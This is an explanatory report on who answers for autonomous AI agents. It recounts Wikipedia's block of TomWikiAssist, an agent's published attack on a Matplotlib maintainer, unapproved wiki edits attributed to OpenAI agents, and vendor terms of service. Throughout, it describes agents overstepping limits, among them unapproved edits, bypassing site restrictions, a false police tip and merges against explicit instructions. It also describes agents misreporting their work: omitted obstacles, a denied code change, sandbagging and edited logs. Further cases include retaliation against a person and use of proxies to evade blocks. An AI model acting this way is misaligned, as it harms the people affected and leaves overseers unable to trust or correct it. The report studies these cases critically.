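In the first week of March, while the narrower guideline still applied, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including ones on Long Bets and two AI safety research ideas, constitutional AI and scalable oversight. Volunteers check every new article on Wikipedia, and on 6 March they flagged the account's writing as AI-generated. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first.

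When SecretSpectre contacted the account, it replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. The agent then disclosed this in a notice on its user page and wrote, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." Under the bot policy, that responsibility belongs to the operator, and an agent can't take it over.

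One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped replying. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, Lebleu went back to TomWikiAssist's page and asked the agent its purpose. It answered at length the next day and gave its operator's full name. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer at Covexent. Lebleu also asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself.

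Another editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent responded on its talk page by accusing this editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had already published that person's name. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one for it. An administrator then revoked its access to the talk page.

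The agent then published posts about the block on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, much as another agent had done after a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib rejected its code. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience.

### What the agent, its operator and the editors said

In *The Interrogation* (2026), TomWikiAssist called the block fair because it had edited "at scale" without applying for approval. It wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself and he had learned of the edits the same way the editors did. It also argued that Wikipedia's rules are written for a person who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next, so it was not quite a bot or a person.

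TomWikiAssist fits the definition of a bot in Wikipedia's bot policy, which covers software that makes changes without any further need for human decisions after launch. The policy makes operators responsible for their bots. Approval is the harder problem, because an operator must describe the task beforehand, and "a general direction" doesn't describe any particular article.

The post is also an unreliable record of events. In it, the agent leaves out its complaint against the editor and states that the string of characters didn't affect its responses, although it had gone silent the first time. The Wikipedian reports that the editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that its operator, Jacobs, had changed the code between the two attempts. He may therefore have been more involved than the post implies. The agent's session logs and a copy of his instructions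 would be much better evidence of what he asked for than the agent's description.

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected both to the string and to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* summarises a Nieman Lab interview in which he accused the community of burying its head in the sand. His objection to being identified has some merit because Wikipedia protects its editors' anonymity, but the bot policy requires a link to the operator's account, not a legal name. Jacobs could have registered under a pseudonym, linked that account to the agent's and answered the editors' questions there.

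The agent also named him, and editors had no immediate way to know whether the name was correct or invented. If it was correct, they had to ask whether any human was responsible for revealing it.

Editors disagreed about whether agents required new rules, in a discussion that had been running since mid-February and drew more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule on "bot-like editing" was enough, since it treats disruptive high-speed or large-scale edits the same whether a person or a program makes them. Others replied that an agent can work at a human pace. The Wikipedian considers that TomWikiAssist did so, although the agent itself used the phrase "at scale".

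One editor thought it made no practical difference whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person pretending to be one, and suspected that anyone in the discussion could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected. Undetected agents seem the more serious concern, because administrators could already block TomWikiAssist once they knew what it was, and new rules alone wouldn't help them find an undisclosed agent.

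### Edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and related projects, later had to look for agents that nobody had declared to it. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Foundation didn't run those sites, but it investigated whether agents, especially OpenAI's, had affected its own.

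The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), published on 5 October, reports edits to Wikimedia wikis that the Foundation believes OpenAI's agents made. Its author was Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are pages set aside for practice, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these potentially malicious and thinks they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other websites for the agents. Nobody had sought the community's approval for any of the edits.

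Some news reports were less exact. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, described the edits as "not published". The Foundation's claim is narrower, because a saved sandbox edit is public even if few people look at it. Greig's article links to a list of the edits that the Foundation released.

The missing approval matters more for some edits than for others. The English Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators run a very small number of sandbox tests without approval, from any account. If the same rule applied on the wikis concerned, a few of the sandbox edits might have been acceptable had an operator been testing a program. But OpenAI would have had to know about the tests to take responsibility for them. The exemption wouldn't cover the changes to the citation tool in any case.

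The agents also appear to have used Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Some tried to misuse it and failed, and others kept notes there about their tasks. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate with each other, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Downloading placed the heaviest burden on Wikimedia's systems. Agents that the Wikimedia Foundation believes were OpenAI's made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's search service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and has not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage,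 according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

Because the investigation concentrated on OpenAI, the results don't show how much other companies' agents edit. The statement also doesn't specify what evidence connected the edits to OpenAI. Deckelmann mentions "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity" and repeatedly uses phrases such as "we believe".

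### Finding the operator

| | What the bot policy requires | TomWikiAssist | The edits attributed to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before each task, apart from limited tests | None | None |
| How others learn that a program is editing | From the bot's account | Editors noticed the writing, and the agent confirmed it | The Foundation investigated |
| How they learn who operates it | From a link to the operator's account | The agent gave a name | The Foundation inferred it |
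| Who answers questions | The operator | The agent on Wikipedia, and Jacobs in interviews | OpenAI, which is reviewing the activity with the Foundation |

Volunteers learned what TomWikiAssist was and who probably ran it using only the text of the articles and a talk page. They were lucky that the agent answered truthfully about being an AI. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. It stopped editing and administrators blocked it, but editors never had the kind of long conversation with it that had led them to Jacobs in the TomWikiAssist case.

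OpenAI's case was harder to investigate, but the operator was an organisation with the staff and records to examine what happened. The Foundation can question OpenAI and has publicly criticised it for not doing enough to monitor its agents. Wikipedia's editors have less influence over an individual operator. They can block the agent's account and may sanction the operator's own account, but a new operator may not have one.

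Even when an agent's operator is known, it may not be clear whether a person decided on the edits. If TomWikiAssist's description is accurate, Jacobs didn't approve any of its articles before they appeared. The Foundation didn't say in its statement what tasks OpenAI had given its agents, or whether anyone at the company knew they were editing wikis.

Deckelmann wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify, so the owners can choose how to deal with them. Schemes that give agents their own identities could save the Foundation much of the work of finding out whose agents they are. But to learn why an agent changed a citation tool's settings, the Foundation would still need the operator's instructions and the agent's logs, which OpenAI would have to provide.

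## Agents that publish posts and research reports

After Wikipedia's administrators blocked the agent TomWikiAssist, it could still write about them on a blog, where they could not remove what it wrote. When an agent only drafts a post, whoever reads the draft decides whether to publish it, but an agent with a web hosting account can publish without that review. The first human reader may then be a stranger or the person the post is about, who has to find someone to complain to. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, after he had refused its code. He did not know who was running the agent.

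### A refused pull request

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. After coding agents caused a surge of poor contributions, its maintainers required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood it, according to a passage by Shambaugh in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The July 2025 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* was less explicit. It told people who used AI to make sure they "fully understand the proposed changes" and could explain why they were correct, but its section on AI did not mention agents that open pull requests themselves.

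The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Its pull request replaced one function for joining columns of numbers with a faster one. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files, but the automated build failed almost at once because the new function doesn't suit every shape of data. The agent then narrowed the change to three places it considered safe. It measured a 36 per cent fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

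Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was meant for human contributors. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer describing it than making the change would have taken. The project keeps such "good first issues" so that new programmers can learn to contribute by solving them, and he thinks the effort of writing them up is wasted on an agent.

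After refusing the pull request, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having. This second reason would have led them to reject the code from anyone. The agent's complaint that nobody had reviewed its code before closing the pull request appears accurate.

### The attack on Shambaugh

According to the agent's post of 11 February, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it next used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and his past work on Matplotlib. It found at least seven merged pull requests that improved performance, including one with a 25 per cent speed-up. It took this as proof of hypocrisy, since he had merged that change but refused the agent's 36 per cent speed-up. The comparison is weak because percentages measured on different operations are a poor guide to which change is more useful, and Shambaugh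 had refused the code because the issue was meant for other contributors.

The agent wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping, then linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. It later listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

The agent published the post with the same commands it used to submit the code. Its blog ran on GitHub Pages, a service that turns the files in a repository into a website, so the agent only had to commit the text and upload it. Matplotlib's repository belonged to the project, and a maintainer had to approve the agent's small change to three files before it could be added. The blog's repository belonged to the agent's own account, so the agent could publish an accusation against a named individual without waiting for a person to approve it.

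Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is his impression of his own case, not a count, but it is plausible that readers who saw only the agent's version found it convincing.

Shambaugh was also better prepared than most people would be. He had already recognised the account as an AI agent, had experimented with such tools himself, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Someone without that knowledge might have thought the author was an obsessive human who wished them harm.

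### Finding someone to complain to

GitHub's terms hold a person responsible for both personal and machine accounts, so on paper somebody was always responsible for the account. The version of 5 May 2026 still barred bots from registering accounts, according to *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. But the person who registers only has to supply a valid email address. A 2024 copy of the terms makes a real name optional for ordinary free accounts.

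Shambaugh knew that an operator existed but had no way to reach them. He publicly asked anyone running an agent on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous but had to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. GitHub could presumably have removed the page or written to the address it had on file, but neither step would have let Shambaugh question the operator directly.

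In a reply on its website's repository, the agent argued that its operator could not be responsible in the way an employer is, because an employer can warn or dismiss a worker who misbehaves, while an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions. This argument is weak, because an operator can rewrite the instructions, withdraw the agent's logins or switch it off, which is more control than any employer has over a worker. The comment also gave a muddled account of who had deployed the agent, and Shambaugh advised readers not to rely on it.

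He saw a deeper problem with holding the agent accountable. People tell the truth partly because a lie can ruin their reputation. An agent's owner can edit it, copy it or abandon its name, so a bad reputation gives the agent itself no reason to behave better.

### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh at first considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who opposed it. Or the agent might have decided to write it based on general instructions to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated, treating the refusal as an obstacle to its purpose.

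The first evidence came from GitHub's public activity data. Shambaugh used a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The 59 hours of activity on GitHub are good evidence that software was doing the routine work, since nobody types for that long. They are weaker evidence that the agent published the post without human direction, because a person could have sent it a single message at any point and GitHub's data would look the same. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on security specialist Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know that the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

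The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the operator's account. The project was a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It had instructions to schedule tasks that would check for mentions on GitHub, find repositories, commit code and open pull requests. The operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

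By this account, the operator gave little day-to-day guidance, mostly short messages such as "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want." The operator denied starting the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry response, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. It described the agent as "a scientific programming God!" that should have strong opinions, and included the line "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" The agent was to push back if people or other AIs tried to intimidate it, and to champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contained instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

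The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because getting a model to misbehave often takes elaborate tricks to get past its safety training. He could easily see how an agent with these instructions could produce the post.

The file also doesn't reliably show what the operator wanted. OpenClaw lets agents rewrite their own personality files, and this one included an invitation to do so, provided the agent told the user. The operator said they could not tell which version of the agent had introduced or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down", so a person may not have written that line.

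Shambaugh believed the operator's claim that nobody had planned the post. That seems the most likely explanation, since it fits the activity data and the file, and the operator's account includes unflattering details, such as leaving the agent running for six days after the attack. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to deny it.

Outsiders are now unlikely to settle the matter. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and its server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). The AI companies may each hold part of the conversations, but the rotation between models was meant to prevent any one company from having all of them.

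Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the post matters less than many people think, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. He is right about the person attacked, but the answer does change what the operator has to justify. An operator who ordered the post must defend its contents. One who never read it can't just say they didn't write it, and must explain why they let an agent publish about real people without anyone checking.

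The operator apologized anonymously and conditionally ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize"). Shambaugh got a partial explanation, and the agent stopped. Any reputational damage fell on the name MJ Rathbun, which the operator could discard.

### Matplotlib's stricter rule

By June 2026, Matplotlib had rewritten its policy. The new version of its *Contributing guide* makes contributors responsible for whatever their tools produce. It prohibits using AI agents to open issues or pull requests, or to post comments. Contributors may use AI to understand existing code or get ideas for a solution, but not to solve a problem they couldn't solve without it. Maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. The form for a new pull request includes a question about whether and how the contributor used AI.

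These rules would have given Shambaugh a clearer reason to refuse the code. But they would not have revealed who ran the agent, and they don't apply to the agent's blog. The project can ban an account or report it to GitHub, which matters to a contributor who wants to keep working on the project but has little effect on an operator who can register another account.

### A false report with a publisher behind it

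People using AI also misreported the affair. The technology news site Ars Technica attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His site blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

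This text had an editor, at least in principle, but the false quotations were still published. This time, though, Shambaugh knew which organisation to ask for a correction. The site published a statement, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers also knew whom to be angry with, and left more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh thought the statement was too brief, because it could leave readers unsure whether the underlying story was true, but he called the episode an example of the system working.

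### Why journals refuse AI authors

In research publishing, this kind of responsibility is part of being an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means helping to investigate and resolve any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity.

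In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It requires people who use AI to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. *Nature* gave much the same reason when it ruled out AI authors that January. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

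None of these objections depends on how well the AI writes or reasons. A model could design a sound experiment, analyse it correctly and write every sentence of the paper, and it would still fail the fourth requirement. A person who only supervised the work can answer for it but might struggle to meet the first two requirements for authorship, so the committee's criteria are awkward to apply to a paper produced almost entirely by an agent.

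In 2023, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, told authors not to list AI language tools as authors. It also made each person who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were generated. Posting there is much quicker than publishing in a journal, so the rule shows that a site can require responsible people without requiring peer review first.

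### A conference that required AI authors

In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held an online conference, Agents4Science, that reversed the usual authorship rule by requiring an AI system to be the first author of each paper and do most of the work, with people as co-authors. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts assessed the papers that the AI reviewers rated highest. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

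The design made the AI's part visible, where a journal's author list would have hidden it. Submitters also had to describe how much the AI and the humans had each contributed to stages such as forming the hypothesis and writing the text. These descriptions come closer than a single list of names to separating who wrote a change from who accepted it. But they depend on the submitters' honesty, and an AI system listed as first author still could not answer for a mistake. A reader who found an invented result would still need to ask the human co-authors about it.

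### A named person or an account

| | MJ Rathbun's blog | A news site such as Ars Technica | A research journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name required before publication | An account name | The publication's, and usually the reporter's | The human authors' |
| Who could stop the text | The operator, if watching | An editor | Editors, usually advised by reviewers |
| Who answers a complaint | The agent, or an operator who chooses to come forward | The publication and the reporter | The authors and the journal |
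| What may follow | Removal of the page or account | A correction or retraction, and damage to the reporter's reputation | A correction or retraction, and sometimes an inquiry by the author's employer |

When a journal requires named authors, it mainly gives them something to lose if the paper is wrong and gives readers someone to contact with questions. The names do not prove that the authors checked what an AI wrote, because people can sign a paper they have barely read, just as reviewers can approve code they have barely read.

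Blog hosts had less need for such a rule, because the owner of an account had usually written the posts and could be embarrassed by them. Requiring public names now would harm the many people, including Wikipedia's editors, who have good reasons to write anonymously. Shambaugh made a narrower request for a way to recognise agents and trace them to the operators responsible, which platforms would have to enforce. An operator could then keep a pseudonym in public, as long as someone with the power to demand an answer could find them.

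## How reliable an agent's account of its own work is

MJ Rathbun's operator kept up with the agent mainly by sending it short questions, and so knew mostly what it mentioned in its replies. Many people who hand a task to an agent also rely on its account. They come back when it has finished, and its summary is the first evidence they see of what it did. If the summary looks fine, they may not look at anything else.

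### Three kinds of account

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to change the version number to 0.1.1 and run the tests. When the agent stops, it writes a final report, perhaps "Version updated, all tests pass". The session also leaves a log of the agent's actions, including the output of each command. If the maintainer later asks why a settings file also changed, the agent writes an explanation.

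| Account | Who writes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent, when it stops | It can leave things out |
| Log of actions | Mostly the software that runs the agent | It is long, and few people read it |
| Later explanation | The agent, when someone asks | It may be a plausible guess |

The log is the best evidence of the three because the agent doesn't write most of it. If a test failed, the log contains the failure even if the agent reports success. But the log can include the agent's comments and written reasoning, and those parts deserve no more trust than its report. If the log is a file on the computer where the agent works, the agent could in principle edit it. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

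Checking an agent's logs can depend partly on the agent itself when there are too many for people to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first pass picked out, which were more than any human team could read. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

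An agent's later explanation of its work is the weakest evidence. A language model has no private memory of its reasons to consult, so it composes an answer from the text available to it, which in a new session may be only the code and some notes. In the Ukrainian news report *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, from РБК-Україна, Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig argues that questioning a model about its actions proves nothing. He says the model almost always apologises after a session that went badly, even if its decision was right.

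An agent's denials can also be unreliable. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed a safety feature from a program, left this out of its completion report and then denied having done it when the developer asked, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it should pause for approval. The model should be open about its actions, especially any that the user might find surprising or outside the scope. The Model Spec treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of deception.

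Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, staying within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and being honest about what it did, what it didn't do and any mistakes it made. It should take particular care before a destructive action, when waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay. If it can't do a task as specified, it is much better for it to say so than to get around a safeguard. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. TomWikiAssist, which ran on Claude, did not deny it when a Wikipedia editor contacted it.

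Neither company wants an agent that stops at every step. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the large model it introduced in September 2026, fills routine gaps from context and makes sensible assumptions if the user doesn't reply, but waits for input on consequential decisions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests that developers using the later GPT-6.2 models instruct them to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions, state what they assumed, and check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

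This leaves much to the agent's judgement. It has to recognise which steps are consequential to ask about them, and recognise its own assumptions to report them. If it treats the version number as a routine detail, it may never mention that the release date was unclear.

OpenAI also notes in its guidance that after a long task, the final answer may contain abbreviations and shorthand from the model's reasoning or from other agents. The maintainer may learn very little from such a report, even if it is honest. OpenAI suggests asking for an answer that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed the work.

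### Reports that leave out obstacles

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limits, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across different settings.

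The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and hadn't taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communicating its actions. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

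The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means taking a shortcut to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because an agent that keeps trying after an error has more chances to exceed its instructions than one that gives up, and more to explain afterwards.

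OpenAI drew these conclusions from its own tests, and the news reports give no rates. The conclusions are still fairly persuasive, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a reason to drop a major release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card's summary, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

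The word "known" rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agent never noticed the problem. Suppose the agent raising the version number can't find a file that half the tests need. It runs the other half and reports that the tests passed. The tests it ran did pass, but a maintainer who relies on that report to merge the change wrongly believes that all the tests ran.

OpenAI has added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who build their own agents on the same models would presumably have to write similar instructions themselves. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

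An agent that reports an obstacle isn't necessarily being honest either. On some research tasks, OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do the work badly. A reader of the log could see that the obstacle was false, but usually wouldn't learn why the agent had reported it.

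### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups what Claude did into four categories:

- using a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
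- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has notified each agency. It describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to finish the calculation there, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

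Leaving an obstacle out of a report is more serious when the agent kept going after hitting it. If the report in that case had contained only the finished calculation, the result would have looked like ordinary use of the tool. The error message was the reader's best clue that something else had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic observed these two habits in different models, so their findings don't show how often the two occur together.

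The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July, Anthropic had it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Posing as a witness, Claude wrote that it remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

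Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The Philadelphia police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. The website had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

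The form had no name on it, so the police could not have traced the tip to Claude or Anthropic from their copy alone. The evidence connecting the tip to an agent was in Anthropic's transcript, and Anthropic had to find that evidence and choose to report it.

It was harder to tell from the transcript why Claude sent the tip. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis. Its current explanation is plausible given the task. Claude's intent would have mattered little to the police if an officer had spent a day looking for the person in the tip.

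### The limits of written instructions

For the example tasks, Claude was instructed not to log in or share personal information, but it was not forbidden to submit forms. Whoever wrote the instructions apparently didn't foresee a police website. A rule against submitting would have covered the police form, but an agent can break such a rule by misjudging which click is the last one. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page.

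*Who Approved This?* describes a session at Bashi AI that started a worker, meaning a second agent with one limited job, on 19 August. The worker was assigned research and explicitly told to report and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not reveal this, and the team learned of it from a routine query. The evidence is an incident record written the same day. The transcript no longer exists, so nobody can check whether something in the session had seemed to permit the merges.

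Manji's team responded to mistakes like this by writing standing corrections into files for later sessions to read. They wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. Software fully enforced 3 and partly enforced 7, while the other 35 existed only as written instructions. Manji classified them with a model's help and without a second person's check, so a few may belong in a different group. That would not change the overall finding that most of the corrections worked only if someone gave the session the right file and the agent followed it.

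The company's approval rule shows the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. Once GitHub enforced the rule on the main branch, it applied regardless of what an agent had read or misunderstood. But after a pull request was approved, a session could still merge it through Manji's account, even if it had been instructed not to. After its own investigation, Anthropic enforced a limit by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a false tip however the agent interprets its task.

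Sessions at Bashi AI also ended with a written hand-off, and new ones began from a written brief. An agent that reads "all tests pass" in a hand-off may build on it without rerunning the tests, so one omission can spread through several pieces of work. By the time a person asks what happened, several reports may agree because they were all copied from the first.

The same weakness affects any record of consent that an agent can write. *Who Approved This?* argues that a record of consent is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. A session with access to Manji's account could write "the lead has approved this" in a pull request even if Manji had never seen it.

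## What vendor terms and the law say about who answers

Nobody can now establish whether Manji read the changes that agents approved through the lead's account. If one of those changes harmed a customer, somebody might still have to pay, because contracts and the law can assign the cost to a person or company without settling who made the decision. They usually assign it to whoever uses the agent, and they seldom require a record of whether a person checked its work.

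### What users agree to

Every AI coding tool has terms of service, a contract that users accept when they open an account. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 such documents from the providers of nine tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Cursor, in the versions from February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

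Providers generally give users the rights to the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users bear the risk of using the service, including the risk of any actions it takes.

Some terms also require the user to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses if somebody else sues it. Suppose an agent copies a competitor's code into release 0.1.1, and the competitor sues JetBrains, which made the tool. Under JetBrains' AI terms, the user would have to defend JetBrains against that claim. Replit and Cursor have indemnity clauses too. OpenAI offers to indemnify some business customers, but they lose that protection if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

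Users may recover little from a provider. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or an amount based on what the user paid, whichever is greater. A developer who lost $50,000 because Claude deleted a database would get almost nothing under that cap, unless local law overrode it.

Treude's main criticism is that the terms treat anything an agent does as the user's own use of the tool. This made sense when a programmer saw each suggestion before accepting it, but the same terms also cover someone whose standing instruction produced a hundred pull requests. Treude adds that providers rarely show users' duties under the terms in the product itself, so a developer may see them only when creating an account.

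More recent terms don't seem to be moving towards sharing the risk. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

When the customer is a company, as it often is, the terms don't settle who inside it must answer for a change. They would not help Bashi AI choose between Manji, whose account approved a change, and the engineer whose account proposed it.

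### Nine steps that the contracts don't mention

Treude suggested tying responsibility to particular events in the work, such as approving a plan or merging a change. Farrag and Saber tested how far vendors already do this. They collected 121 items, of which 107 were distinct documents:

- the documentation for Copilot's background agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code
- GitHub's descriptions of its own controls
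- 18 policy documents from seven providers

They then divided a change into nine steps: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging, and putting the result into use. For each step, they noted who may act, whose name the platform records, who must check the work, who bears the consequences, and what record remains.

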